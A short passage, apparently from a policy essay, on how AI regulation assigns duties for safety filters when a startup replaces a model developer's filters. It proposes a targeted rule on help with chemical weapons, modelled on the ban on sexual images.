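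The Act covers this gap mainly through the model duties. They make one well-informed company responsible for a danger that could appear in thousands of products, and they already apply, unlike the high-risk duties. But they work only if the developer controls or at least monitors what its customers do with the safeguards. In the example, the developer could meet its duties by keeping its own filters on for everyone. If it underestimated the effect of letting customers replace them, no rule would require the startup to correct the mistake.

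The ban on sexual images shows that lawmakers could close this gap without treating every chatbot as high-risk. It applies to any system and requires safeguards against one specific harm. A similar rule for help with chemical weapons would make the startup responsible for its own filters. Regulators would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate for a small company that can't inspect the model's weights and may never have seen test results for the model without the developer's filters.
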